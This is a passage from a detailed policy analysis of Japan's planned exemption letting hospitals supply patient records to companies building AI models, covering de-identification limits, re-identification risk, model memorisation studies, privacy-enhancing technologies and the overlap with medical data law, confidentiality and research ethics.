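Results from English or German notes are a poor guide to Japanese ones. Written Japanese has no spaces between words, and many surnames are also ordinary words or place names. Mori means "forest". Kawasaki is a surname, a large city and a childhood disease named after the doctor who described it. Software that removed every "Kawasaki" would delete diagnoses of Kawasaki disease, while software that ignored the word would leave the names of patients called Kawasaki in their records. Hashimoto's disease, a common thyroid disorder, causes the same problem.

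Researchers are testing tools in other languages with less data than English, including Greek in *Morpheus* (2026) and Dutch in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026). Eiji Aramaki of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, a member of the Cabinet Office panel, told the panel about one tool for Japanese. The panel set no minimum accuracy, so an operator has to decide with its outside experts how many missed names are too many. A hospital using the exemption would have to make the same decision with less help.

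Most medical scans are stored in a standard format called DICOM, which keeps the patient's name, date of birth and similar details in labelled fields beside the picture. Under the guidelines quoted in the panel's report, operators treat those fields, and any writing inside the picture, like the same information elsewhere in the record. They can leave the rest of the picture unchanged if it does not identify anyone.

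Software removes identifiers well, but not perfectly. For the *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025), the organisers planted invented identifiers in real scans and asked teams to remove them. The ten teams that finished carried out between 97.9% and 99.9% of the required steps correctly. If each of 60,000 chest scans needed 20 such steps, even a 99.9% success rate would leave about 1,200 mistakes. Some would be harmless, such as a lost technical setting, but others would leave an identifier in the file.

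Head scans raise a further problem that pancreas scans don't, because software can rebuild a face from them. Like the health ministry's guidelines, those for certified operators usually let the face stay, and they judge identification by what an ordinary person could recognise. Face-recognition software can recognise more than that. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 volunteers and compared the pictures with faces rebuilt from their MRI scans. The software picked the right person for 83% of them. Choosing among 84 people is far easier than choosing among the residents of a city, but a company that already holds photographs of likely patients would have a task closer to the easier one.

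### Why a record without a name can still identify someone

Even perfect software would leave much of the detail in the record. In the guidelines' examples of pseudonymisation, the operator deletes the patient's name and the street number of the address but keeps the date of birth, visit dates, height, blood type, illnesses, drugs and test results. The guidelines acknowledge that someone could identify a patient by combining such a record with other information, but they allow this because the legal standard concerns only what the record reveals by itself. They recommend removing further details that a project does not need, for example by giving only the year of birth in a study of adults.

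A few details can be enough to single out a patient. Suppose a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and gives a company a file of their medical details with each patient's sex, age and admission date, but no names. With 2 sexes, 90 possible ages and 365 dates, there are 65,700 possible combinations. If patients are spread evenly over them, the chance that none of the other 19,999 shares a given patient's combination is (1 − 1/65,700)^19,999, or about 74%. Nearly 15,000 patients would each be the only person in the file with their combination. Most of the rest would share theirs with just one other patient.

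Making the details less exact changes the result dramatically.

| What the record shows | Possible combinations | Share of records that are unique |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, age in years, exact date of admission | 65,700 | About 74% |
| Sex, ten-year age band, exact date of admission | 6,570 | About 5% |
| Sex, age in years, month of admission | 2,160 | About 0.01%, or two patients |

Real patients cluster, because hospitals admit many more people in their seventies than in their twenties, and usually more on weekdays than at weekends. A man of 78 admitted on a Monday is likely to share his combination with someone, while a woman of 19 admitted on a Sunday probably does not. This clustering lowers the overall share of unique records, so 74% is a ceiling for these three details alone. But real records contain many more details, and adding the patient's town or diagnosis would make many of the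 vaguer records unique again. For example, a hospital might have only one patient with Fabry disease.

A unique record still has no name attached, so someone can identify the patient only if they know the same details from another source. A local newspaper might report that a man of 47 was taken to hospital on 9 June after an accident at a factory, and his colleagues would know this without reading it. Anyone who knows these details and has the hospital's file can look for a man of 47 admitted that day with injuries. If there is only one, they can also learn his HIV status or his history of depression from his record.

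The Justice Ministry (2025) acknowledged this problem in another field, in a draft answer for the upper house about a planned database of civil court judgments. A designated body will pseudonymise the judgments, but an expert panel had warned that press reports could still reveal who was involved, and that removing too much could make a judgment impossible to follow. The ministry's solution is to let the people in a case ask for further details to be removed. Under the statistical exemption, a patient can also ask the hospital to stop providing her data, or ask the company to stop using it or delete it. But an adult normally needs a legal ground for this, such as unlawful handling, and must first find out that her record was in the file.

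The best-known research on this kind of matching is old and mostly American. Latanya Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that sex, date of birth and five-digit postcode could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle (2006) repeated the exercise with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. The lower figure is still high, and pseudonymised records in the Japanese guidelines' examples keep similar details: sex, full date of birth, and an address without its street number.

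Sweeney later tried an actual attack. For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), she bought a file of hospital stays without patient names, which the state of Washington sold to the public for $50. She then collected 81 newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital. The details in 35 of the stories (43%) matched only one record in the file.

A company usually holds only a sample of patients, but this does not reliably stop an attacker from identifying them. A record that is unique in the sample might match several people in the country, yet an attacker who knows enough about a patient can still be fairly sure of having the right record. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct even when most of the population is missing from the data. In *Estimating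 the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models*, they calculated that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. Few attackers know 15 such details about a stranger, but an employer or an insurer may know many of them.

*Harder Than You Think* (2011), by Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky, describes an attempt to identify people in about 15,000 patient records by matching them with commercially available data. Only two of the matches were correct. But those records met an American standard under which hospitals remove every date more exact than a year and most information about where a patient lives. Records that keep exact dates, as Japan's pseudonymised records may, would give an attacker much more information to match.

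Supporters of the exemption can also point out that an attacker needs access to the records. Anyone could buy Washington's file, whereas a Japanese hospital would send its records to a named company that may use them only for the published project. Under the PPC's draft rules, the company would also need systems to prevent anyone from restoring the original data. These restrictions make an attack by a stranger much less likely, unless the stranger steals the records. They offer less protection against the company's own staff, who already have access, or when the company also runs a pharmacy chain or a health app and knows many of the same patients from that business.

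Removing names is still worthwhile, because identifying a patient then takes a deliberate search rather than just reading the file. The necessity condition could achieve more if the PPC applied it to dates and ages as well as names. In Matsumoto's example, the program needs the 790-day interval between the two scans, but probably not the date of the second, 9 May 2023. A hospital could automatically replace the dates on every scan with intervals, at almost no cost.

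## Does a trained model still hold patient information?

Removing names and dates protects patients while a company holds their records. After training, the company keeps the model and may sell it, put it online or install it in hospitals for years. The statistical exemption is based on the premise that this model is no longer tied to any individual.

### The dispute in the Diet

Expert witnesses challenged that premise, warning the Diet that training does not anonymise data. According to Watanabe's account of the debate, they were concerned about foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. A model trained on personal information may still be personal information after training ends. Someone might restore parts of the data from it or work out whose records the developer had used.

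The government said the risk is extremely low because the exemption requires developers to process personal information until the result is no longer about an individual. It described such a result as even more general than anonymised information.

The government's reply describes what a model must be like to qualify for the exemption, whereas the experts were describing what training does. The legal definition excludes models that reveal patient data but doesn't prevent training from producing them. The reply works well for a table of averages over thousands of patients. A large neural network, however, has millions or billions of adjustable weights, enough to store details of single records alongside the general patterns. Only testing can show whether a particular model meets the definition.

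### How a model can retain a record

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on the examples. Thousands of similar records of ordinary pneumonia change the weights in much the same way, so no single record has much effect. When a patient has a very unusual combination of illnesses, no other record helps, and the software can reduce the errors on that patient's record only by fitting the weights to it. The model then retains details of the individual record, which is called memorisation.

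A review of language models in healthcare, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, notes that these models memorise rare and unique passages far more often than common text. They can do so without overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the model performs worse on new ones. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models need some memorisation to reach their best accuracy on data with many rare cases, such as medical data.

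Memorisation can expose patients in two main ways. In extraction, someone gets the model to reproduce details from a training record, such as a name or a sentence from a doctor's note. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It usually works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records used in their training. What membership reveals depends on the dataset. If a company trained its model on all kinds of chest scans, membership shows only that the person had a scan, but if it used only scans from cancer patients, membership reveals the diagnosis.

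Both are hard to measure, because a good model also makes accurate predictions about patients outside its training data. A model that predicts HIV from a list of HIV drugs, for example, is applying medical knowledge. Researchers therefore compare the model's results for patients in the training data with its results for similar patients who were left out, and count only the difference as memorisation.

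### Doctors' notes

The clearest evidence of extraction comes from free text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system without removing names. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first suggested diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. But across 10,000 responses, the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information from the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The names included those of doctors as well as patients.

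Removing names first would have prevented much of this, but not all. The researchers read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the original notes and found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of alcohol, drug or similar problems.

The model leaked far more when the researchers gave it longer prompts. With 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of context, about 2% of its responses contained a run of at least 30 tokens copied from the records. With 500 tokens, the share was 28%. Before the model had seen any Yale records, the share with the longer prompts was already 7%, probably because hospital notes contain so many stock phrases. The 28% applies to someone who already has a page of a patient's notes, which few outsiders do.

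Stopping training early only partly limited memorisation. In a related model, Med-Llama-3, memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes raised the memorisation rate from 7.5% to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse. A company that stops training when accuracy peaks would avoid this later increase but not the earlier one.

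In a test on Meditron, another medical language model, up to 87% of the memorised passages also survived further training for a new task. Those passages came from clinical guidelines, not patients' notes. Even so, a developer who buys a model trained on hospital notes and adapts it should not assume that the further training erases any notes the model memorised.

### Coded records

Leakage was much smaller in models trained on coded entries for diagnoses, drugs and test results. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue a patient's history, using 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital dataset for researchers. When the model predicted the next 100 entries, it did at most 0.7 percentage points better for patients in the training data than for others. The researchers then gave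 it just enough of each depressed patient's history to be unique to that patient, leaving out the depression diagnosis. At its most accurate stage, the model produced that diagnosis in 16.4% of its continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it.

In their last test, the researchers made sure that medical knowledge could not help the model. They trained a second copy after attaching a random label, A or B, to each patient's history, and checked whether the model could recover the label. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest, a small but real difference. A model that they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.000. That was a worst case, but it is a warning for developers working on rare diseases, who may have no more than 1,000 patients to train on. The main model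 was small, with about 50 million weights, so a much larger one might retain more.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model, EHRMamba2, on the same hospital dataset. The model never revealed a sensitive diagnosis when given only a patient's age. When given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition, and 72% of those flags were correct.

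A correct prediction is not necessarily a leak. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, but a doctor might also have suspected HIV from that count. It is harder to explain why the model, given little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls and a short emergency visit, predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories it generated. The researchers recommend extra checks for patients over 85 and those with a diagnosis that occurs only once in the data, because leaked details would be easier to trace to them.

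### Scans and the patients most exposed

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on chest X-rays that existing image models had converted into lists of numbers. They measured the share of training patients' images that a membership test could detect while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other images. On CheXpert, a public American collection, the share ranged from 0.5% to 12.4%, depending on the image model and the classifier.

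Using the same image model with the simplest type of classifier cut the worst result from 12.4% to 2.9%, and the diagnoses were no less accurate. Training the larger classifier for five passes instead of thirty reduced the figure to a similar level, but with one image model it lowered accuracy on a second dataset by about two points. Both changes are still worth trying before more demanding protection.

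The most exposed patients had many findings, rare findings or scans unlike anyone else's. How clearly an image showed a patient's age, sex or race made almost no difference. But under the more reliable scoring methods, all these features together explained less than a third of the variation in exposure between patients, so a hospital could not reliably identify the most exposed patients in advance and exclude them from the training data.

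A model's average privacy risk can hide a much higher risk to some patients. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that tested models trained on seven medical datasets. The tests failed for a large proportion of the data, but linked some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. They worked best on groups with few members in the dataset, which could include ethnic minorities or people with unusual anatomy. Larger models were more vulnerable.

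The attacker in these tests needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's data and enough computing power to train similar models for comparison. Few people have all three. An attacker who has the patient's data has already invaded her privacy, but could still learn something new about her. For example, a blood test may not show that a patient has cancer, but finding that test in the training data of a model for cancer treatment would suggest that she has or had it.

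The government's phrase "extremely low" fairly describes the risk to the average patient in a large coded dataset. It understates the risk when a language model is fine-tuned on unprocessed notes, and for the unusual patients whom membership tests can pick out with near certainty.

### How a public notice can sharpen a test

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how many people might have been in the data. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 people, and a test flags 1% of them and 0.1% of everyone else.

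| People who might be in the data | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 990 | About 9% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 10 | About 91% |

The test is equally good in both rows, missing 99% of members. The chances differ because the larger population contains far more non-members to flag by mistake. With the strongest result from the X-ray study, a test that flags 12.4% of members, the chances would be about 56% and 99%.

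The details in a public notice that help patients recognise their own files, such as the department and the years covered, also let an attacker rule out nearly everyone else in Japan. This moves the test from the first row of the table towards the second. Notices should still include these details, because most patients have more to gain from knowing where their records went than from keeping the details from an attacker. But a company should test its model on the assumption that an attacker has read the notice.

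### When a patient comes back

Memorisation can also affect a patient's care even when nobody attacks the model. Hospitals that supply records are likely to use the trained model, often on the same patients. Knolle and colleagues studied this with heart tracings, chest X-rays and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then compared how models trained with and without a patient's old records assessed that patient's new ones.

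When a model had been trained on a patient's old records, its new assessment of that patient shifted towards their earlier state of health. If patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their healthy records were more likely to miss it. Most of the shifts were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points, and some appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

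The type of model mattered a great deal. On the emergency records, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of new records and 93.5% of the old ones. For logistic regression, a much simpler method, the shares were 0.04% and 0.8%.

Simple models can also reveal information about the patients in their training data. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies the groups of patients whose records a developer used for training, such as people in a small study or with a rare type of cancer. It reports that logistic regression, a simple model, is particularly vulnerable.

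A hospital could avoid the problem of returning patients by not using the program on anyone whose records helped train it, but it would need to know who those patients were. Removing names makes them harder to identify, and so does the company's duty to delete records it no longer needs. The hospital could keep its own list of the patients whose records it supplied, but that list would be another sensitive file to protect.

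### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of the privacy-enhancing technologies discussed in the Diet that mathematically limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one record. The developer usually caps each record's influence during training and adds random noise to every adjustment of the weights.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, M the training process and S any set of possible results. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

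P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values stricter, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an insurer that studies the model would have a 1% chance of concluding that a patient had cancer if her record had been left out. Including her record can raise that chance to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, and to 2.7% if ε is 1, ignoring δ. The same formula limits membership inference.

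| ε | e^ε | Most members a test can flag if it flags 0.1% of non-members | Greatest certainty about someone who had an even chance of being in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit | 99.97% |

By this measure, the 12.4% result in the X-ray study could not have occurred in a model trained with an ε below about 4.8. The limits usually apply to single records, so a patient with five scans in the data has weaker protection unless the developer caps their combined influence on the model.

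Strict values of ε reduce accuracy, so medical developers often choose looser ones. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) used about 193,000 chest X-rays in *Preserving Fairness and Diagnostic Accuracy in Private Large-Scale AI Models for Medical Imaging*. At an ε of about 8, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.87 on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1. Real attackers usually do much less well than the worst case shown in the table, which suggests that an ε of 8 guarantees almost nothing. Alexander Ziller and colleagues (2024) found in *Reconciling Privacy and Accuracy in AI for Medical Imaging* that even very large values of ε stopped attempts to reconstruct training images, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

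Differential privacy may reduce a model's accuracy mainly for patients with rare diseases. The model learns about them from very few records, and the technique adds noise to hide the influence of single records. Supporters of the exemption most hope to help these patients, who are also among the easiest to expose. Physics World reports that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

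The method does nothing for records before training begins, so the company's staff can still read them.

### Other privacy-enhancing technologies

In federated learning, the records stay in each hospital. The hospitals train copies of the model on their own computers and send only the changes in the weights to the company, which combines them. This would meet the Japan Medical Association's main objection, because no company would receive the files. However, the combined model can still memorise records, and the changes in the weights can themselves reveal something about them. The loss of accuracy can be very small. In *Federated Learning in Medicine*, Micah Sheller and colleagues (2020) trained a program across ten institutions to outline brain tumours, and it reached 99% of the quality of one trained on pooled data. The greater obstacle is that every hospital needs suitable computers and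 staff to run them.

Computation on encrypted data lets a company work with records it cannot read. This protects the records during processing, but the finished model, once decrypted, may have memorised as much patient information as any other. The main drawback is that encrypted calculations are far slower. In *End-to-End Privacy Preserving Deep Learning on Multi-Institutional Medical Imaging* (2021), Georgios Kaissis and colleagues combined federated learning, differential privacy and encryption to classify children's chest X-rays. Their model performed about as well as one trained without these protections. They encrypted only the steps that combined the hospitals' updates and analysed new scans, which is much easier than encrypting all of training.

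Synthetic data consists of invented records that imitate the statistics of real ones. A company can use these records without seeing a real file, but the generator that produces them must be trained on real patients' records and can memorise them. In *EHR-Safe* (2023), Jinsung Yoon and colleagues reported that models trained on their synthetic hospital records were within 3% of the accuracy of models trained on real ones. The loss of accuracy may be greater for rare conditions, since Tonekaboni and colleagues found that EHRMamba2 generated uncommon codes less often than they occurred in real records.

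Unlearning removes a record's influence from a model after training, for example when a company accepts a patient's request to delete her data. The surest way is to retrain the model without her record. Leaving out one patient among 60,000 would hardly affect accuracy, but retraining could be very expensive. Faster methods adjust the existing model, and their effect on accuracy depends on the method and the number of records removed. It is also hard to prove that nothing of the record remains. None of these methods changes copies of the model that customers have already downloaded.

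Unlearning is also hard to reconcile with the exemption. To retrain a model without one patient's records, a company needs everyone else's records, but it must delete those when the work no longer requires them. The PPC has not said whether a company may keep training data for this purpose.

Watanabe recommends combining several technologies at different stages, such as removing names before the transfer, using differential privacy during training and filtering personal details from the model's answers. This makes sense because each covers a different weakness. Combining federated learning with differential privacy, for instance, would protect both the patient files and the finished model.

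### What the planned rules require

Under the PPC's October paper, companies would have to prevent anyone from restoring the original data. The government indicated in the Diet that privacy-enhancing technologies could be among the measures for doing this, and said the PPC would study how well they work and how to encourage businesses to adopt them.

The draft does not set a maximum ε or an acceptable rate of membership inference, require a company to test a model before releasing it, or specify who would check the result. The European Union has no numerical limit either, but its data protection law uses the standard of whether singling a person out is "reasonably likely". According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), that standard fits the usual scientific measure, which is the share of training records a test correctly identifies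 while wrongly flagging very few other records. The PPC could adopt the same measure and decide later what figure is acceptable.

The government added that improperly restoring data from statistics or similar results already counts as unlawful acquisition of personal information. This may deter a deliberate attacker, but it is less useful when a model reproduces a patient's name while answering a doctor's ordinary question, because nobody has tried to restore anything.

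The legal consequences are unclear if a model is found to leak patient information after its release. Its developer might never have met the definition of making statistics, in which case the hospital would have provided the records without a valid exemption. The hospital could hardly have known this, since it provided the records before the model existed. The PPC would need to say whether a hospital that made reasonable checks beforehand is protected from liability.

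The upper house committee's resolution names two risks, that AI models will identify people and that they will infer sensitive facts about them. Memorisation is relevant mainly to the first. A model that has memorised nothing can still infer sensitive facts. If it has learned which test results accompany HIV, it can suggest that diagnosis for people whose records no developer used. Differential privacy does not protect these people, because the model would learn almost the same pattern whichever single record the developer left out. Only limits on who uses the model, and for what, can help. The PPC's paper reprints the committee's request, but none of the four systems it would require of companies deals specifically with inference.

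Until the PPC sets a test, a hospital can ask for one in its written agreement with the company. The company could leave some patients' records out of training, compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour on the training records, and report the results for the most exposed patients as well as the average. The *Nature* study also recommends checking the risk to individual patients before releasing a model. The company would have to run the test before deleting the records, because the comparison requires them.

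## How the exemption fits with medical data law, confidentiality and research ethics

A hospital transfer that meets every condition of the exemption complies with the APPI, but not necessarily with other rules. Doctors have a duty of confidentiality under the Penal Code, and medical research has its own ethics guidelines. Japan also has a separate law for supplying patient records to researchers and companies, which sets stricter conditions than the exemption.

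### The Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act

The Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act took effect on 11 May 2018. It makes an exception to the APPI's consent rule for medical research and development, and places a certified operator between hospitals and the people who want to study their records. The Cabinet Office, which runs the system, explains the steps in *Progress of the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act* (2025).

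A hospital, clinic or municipality first notifies each patient that it intends to supply their records. If a patient objects, the provider must stop supplying that patient's records. Otherwise, it sends the records to the operator with names attached, so that the operator can link the records of a patient treated in several places. The operator then removes identifying details and supplies the resulting data to universities, drug makers and device makers.

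The government examines an operator's security and management before certifying it, because an operator may hold named records on millions of people. The operator's staff have a legal duty of confidentiality and face penalties for breaking it. Contractors that handle data for an operator, such as NTT Data and Hitachi, also need certification.

At first, operators could supply only anonymised information. In 2023 the Diet changed the law to let them supply pseudonymised information too, from 1 April 2024. Because pseudonymised records are easier to trace to a patient, only users certified by the state can receive them. According to the Cabinet Office's 2024 paper on the Act, the law also forbids these users to re-identify anyone and penalises misuse.

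The Act covers information about a person's physical and mental state, but not income or employment, although both affect health. Operators also cannot use the records of patients who died before the hospital could notify them.

### Three operators after eight years

The Cabinet Office's *Outline of Certified Operators* (2026) gives the position at the end of July 2026.

| Operator | First certified | Bodies supplying records | People covered | Approved projects |
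|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Data Initiative (LDI) | December 2019 | 62 | About 3.71 million | 68 |
| J-MIMO, the Japan Medical Association's affiliate | June 2020 | 110 | About 2.81 million | 52 |
| FAST-HDJ | April 2022 | 10 | About 280,000 | 6 |

The operators together cover about 6.8 million people, although this counts some patients twice because several hospitals supply more than one operator. The 168 participating bodies include a few towns and cities. Japan has about 8,000 hospitals, so at most about 2% supply records. Ehime, a prefecture of modest size, has 22 of the participating bodies, while ten of Japan's 47 prefectures have none. A program trained on this data could therefore miss regional differences in patients or equipment.

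But use is growing. The August 2025 edition of the same figures lists 85 projects, and the edition a year later lists 126. J-MIMO's total rose from 25 to 52. The government aimed to double the number of projects from 53 in October 2024, and the count had reached 114 by March 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat.

Of the 126 projects listed under the Act so far, twelve mention AI or a language model in their titles, including projects to predict which heart failure patients will relapse and to find people at high risk of disease early. Many of the others are feasibility studies, in which a company checks whether the data could answer its question. Only five projects list images among the data they use, so the Act has contributed little to programs that read scans.

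Only two projects are marked as using pseudonymised records. One is a company's study of the effect of a chronic lung disease on heart attacks and similar events. The other, by academic researchers, tests a language model that turns doctors' progress notes into discharge summaries. They were approved in August and October 2025, but nobody had used such records by February 2026.

### The inversion argument

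In the lower house debate, a member of the Centrist Reform Alliance argued that the amendment reversed the expected relationship between the general privacy law and the special law for medical records. One would expect the special law to be the easier way to obtain records, because it has safeguards designed for the purpose. The amendment would allow an uncertified company to receive, under the general law, records that the special law lets only certified operators handle.

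According to Watanabe's account of the debate, the government replied that the laws have different purposes. The APPI covers every sector, and the exemption applies only to making statistics or building AI models that qualify. The government also rejected certification because it saw it as a barrier to data use.

The reply about purposes is partly right. A certified operator continually collects records for projects that nobody has yet thought of. Its users may follow individual patients through years of treatment, for example to see who develops a side effect. A company using the exemption receives records for one published project and may produce only general results. The special law therefore permits more, which is a reason for stricter control. A drug maker that wants to study individual patients will still need the special law.

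But the two routes can also serve the same purpose. Suppose the company that wants 60,000 chest scans to train its tumour detector goes to J-MIMO. The hospitals notify their patients, J-MIMO receives the named scans and pseudonymises them, the state certifies the company, and a committee reviews its project. Under the exemption, the company could train the same model on the same scans without any of these steps. Either way, the model describes no individual patient, so a difference in purpose cannot explain why the exemption gives patients less protection.

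If someone steals 60,000 patient files with names, the harm is the same whether the company was using them to build a general model or to study individuals. In this respect, the company is more like the operator, which also holds identifiable records, than like the operator's users, who never receive names.

Some evidence supports the government's argument about certification. Eight years after the special law took effect, only three operators had certification, and the pseudonymised route had barely begun. A start-up with ten employees could not easily pass an examination designed for a body that holds millions of records. But there are other obstacles, since hospitals have little incentive to take part and notifying patients takes work. J-MIMO doubled its projects in a year even though its certification requirements were not relaxed, which suggests that certified systems can grow once they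 have data and customers.

In the same session, the government also asked the Diet to create a certification scheme for companies that want data held by the state. Ochiai explains that ministers would approve a company's business plan after consulting the PPC on whether the plan complied with the APPI. The government evidently thought companies would use this scheme despite its entry conditions. Hospital records are at least as sensitive as most of the data the scheme covers.

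The Diet could have required certification only for companies receiving identifiable medical records and left retailers and banks free to make statistics without it. A lighter option was to check a company's security once and let it run several projects. Act No. 56 amends both the APPI and the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, as Watanabe notes, so the Diet could have aligned the two laws at the same time.

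The criticism that the two laws are inverted is therefore correct when a company wants identifiable records to train a general model. But it is exaggerated as a description of the two laws overall, because the special law still allows research that the exemption does not.

Tomohiro Kuroda, who criticised the exemption at the upper house hearing, has an interest in the special law because he heads LDI, the largest certified operator. The Japan Medical Association also has an interest in it, through J-MIMO. Kuroda's interest is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it, since he knows better than most people what it takes to protect such records.

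### Doctors' duty of confidentiality

Article 134 of the Penal Code makes it a crime for doctors to disclose, without a justifiable reason, secrets they learn about people through their work. The maximum penalty is six months' imprisonment or a fine of ¥100,000, and prosecutors can bring a case only if the victim files a complaint. Pharmacists and midwives have the same duty, and a separate law covers nurses. Article 134 applies to the individual doctor, whereas the APPI mainly regulates the hospital.

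An Alliance member asked how this duty fits with the exemption. A parliamentary vice-minister at the health ministry answered that the exemption does not automatically make a disclosure lawful. That depends on all the circumstances, including whether the doctor acted reasonably. Following the exemption's conditions, such as the public notice, the written agreement and the limits on use, is one factor in the doctor's favour.

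The exemption only lifts the APPI's requirement for consent and doesn't oblige anyone to hand over records. A doctor who reports a case of tuberculosis to the authorities discloses confidential information because the law requires it. A doctor who shares records under the exemption cannot claim to have had no choice, and has to justify the decision in some other way.

Two requests that both satisfy the APPI could carry very different risks for a doctor. In one, a company wants chest scans under code numbers, without names or exact dates, to train a tumour detector. Its staff would have no practical way to identify the patients, so they probably would not learn anyone's secret. In the other, a company wants complete psychiatric notes to train a language model, and the hospital leaves relatives' names in the text because they are hard to remove. The hospital might meet the necessity condition,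 but a patient who found out would have a much stronger complaint than one in the first case.

Article 134 also does not bind the company's engineers who receive the files, unless they belong to one of the listed professions. The special law does place a duty of confidentiality on operators' staff. Ryo Koriyama asked for something similar in the amendment, but the Diet did not add it.

Prosecutions seem unlikely, since a patient must learn of the transfer and complain. The uncertainty may still deter hospitals, because their lawyers cannot promise a doctor that complying with the APPI is enough.

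### What a hospital can do now

If a company asks a hospital for patient records in December 2026, the hospital cannot use the exemption, because the exemption is not yet in force. Relying on the new law to hand over named records without consent would breach Article 27 of the APPI. If the company can't wait, the hospital could offer joint use of pseudonymised data or refer the company to a certified operator. Neither route guarantees that the company will get what it needs, but hospitals already have written guidance for both.

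A hospital that expects to use the exemption can start by finding out which identifying details it can remove. This is the most useful preparation because it helps with both the necessity condition and confidentiality. The hospital could also send proposed projects to its ethics committee, even where no rule requires this, and ask whether the transfer would surprise patients. If a patient later complained, a written record of why the project was worthwhile and why the company needed each item would help show that the doctors had acted reasonably.

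A hospital should decide who authorises a transfer and give that person the legal and technical advice needed, rather than leave the decision to a single doctor. A radiologist may not know that the hospital's computer department is exporting ten years of scans, and the staff who export them may have no duty under Article 134.

The upper house committee wanted revised medical guidelines on confidentiality and research ethics to settle some of this in advance. In its resolution, reprinted in the PPC's October paper, the committee also asked the government to respect other laws where they have their own rules, and to make sure that businesses know about those rules. Until the guidelines appear, hospitals have only the vice-minister's answer to work from.

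The new guidelines would be most useful if they gave examples. If they stated that sending coded scans for a published project would normally be justified, many hospitals could stop worrying about the easiest cases. Guidelines cannot bind a criminal court, but a doctor who had followed them would find it much easier to show that the disclosure was reasonable.

### The research ethics guidelines

Medical research must also follow the *Ethical Guidelines for Life Science and Medical Research Involving Human Subjects*, which the education, health and economy ministries issued in 2021. The guidelines apply to everyone involved in such research, including companies. Researchers must write a plan, and an ethics committee reviews it. Hospitals and universities treat the guidelines as binding, although they are not a statute.

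Under the research ethics guidelines, researchers can usually use records that hospitals already hold without individual consent, but they must tell patients about the study or make the information easily available, and normally give them a chance to refuse. A hospital that supplies records for a project covered by the guidelines may therefore have to honour refusals even though the APPI no longer requires it.

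It is not clear how many AI projects this will affect. A company that works with a hospital to find early signs of pancreatic cancer is probably doing medical research, but one that buys access to old scans to improve an existing product may argue that it is only developing software. If hospitals accepted that argument, patients would have a right to refuse the academic study but not the commercial project. The guidelines that the upper house requested should deal with this case first.

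The ministries have already revised the ethics guidelines once this year. The education ministry's *Partial Revision of the Ethical Guidelines* (July 2026) explains that repeated changes to match the APPI had made the guidelines complicated and may have held back research. A joint meeting of the three ministries' expert committees had worked on the problem since February 2025. Its *Direction of the Review of the Ethical Guidelines* (December 2025) also recommended a commitment to respect the views of patients and the public.

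The ministries adopted the revision on 27 August 2026 and notified universities, local governments and other bodies that day. It took effect on 1 December. When several institutions carry out a study that involves an intervention or more than minor physical harm, a single ethics committee must now review it for all of them. The same applies in principle to other joint studies. This could save time for a developer that needs scans from ten hospitals, provided its project counts as research.

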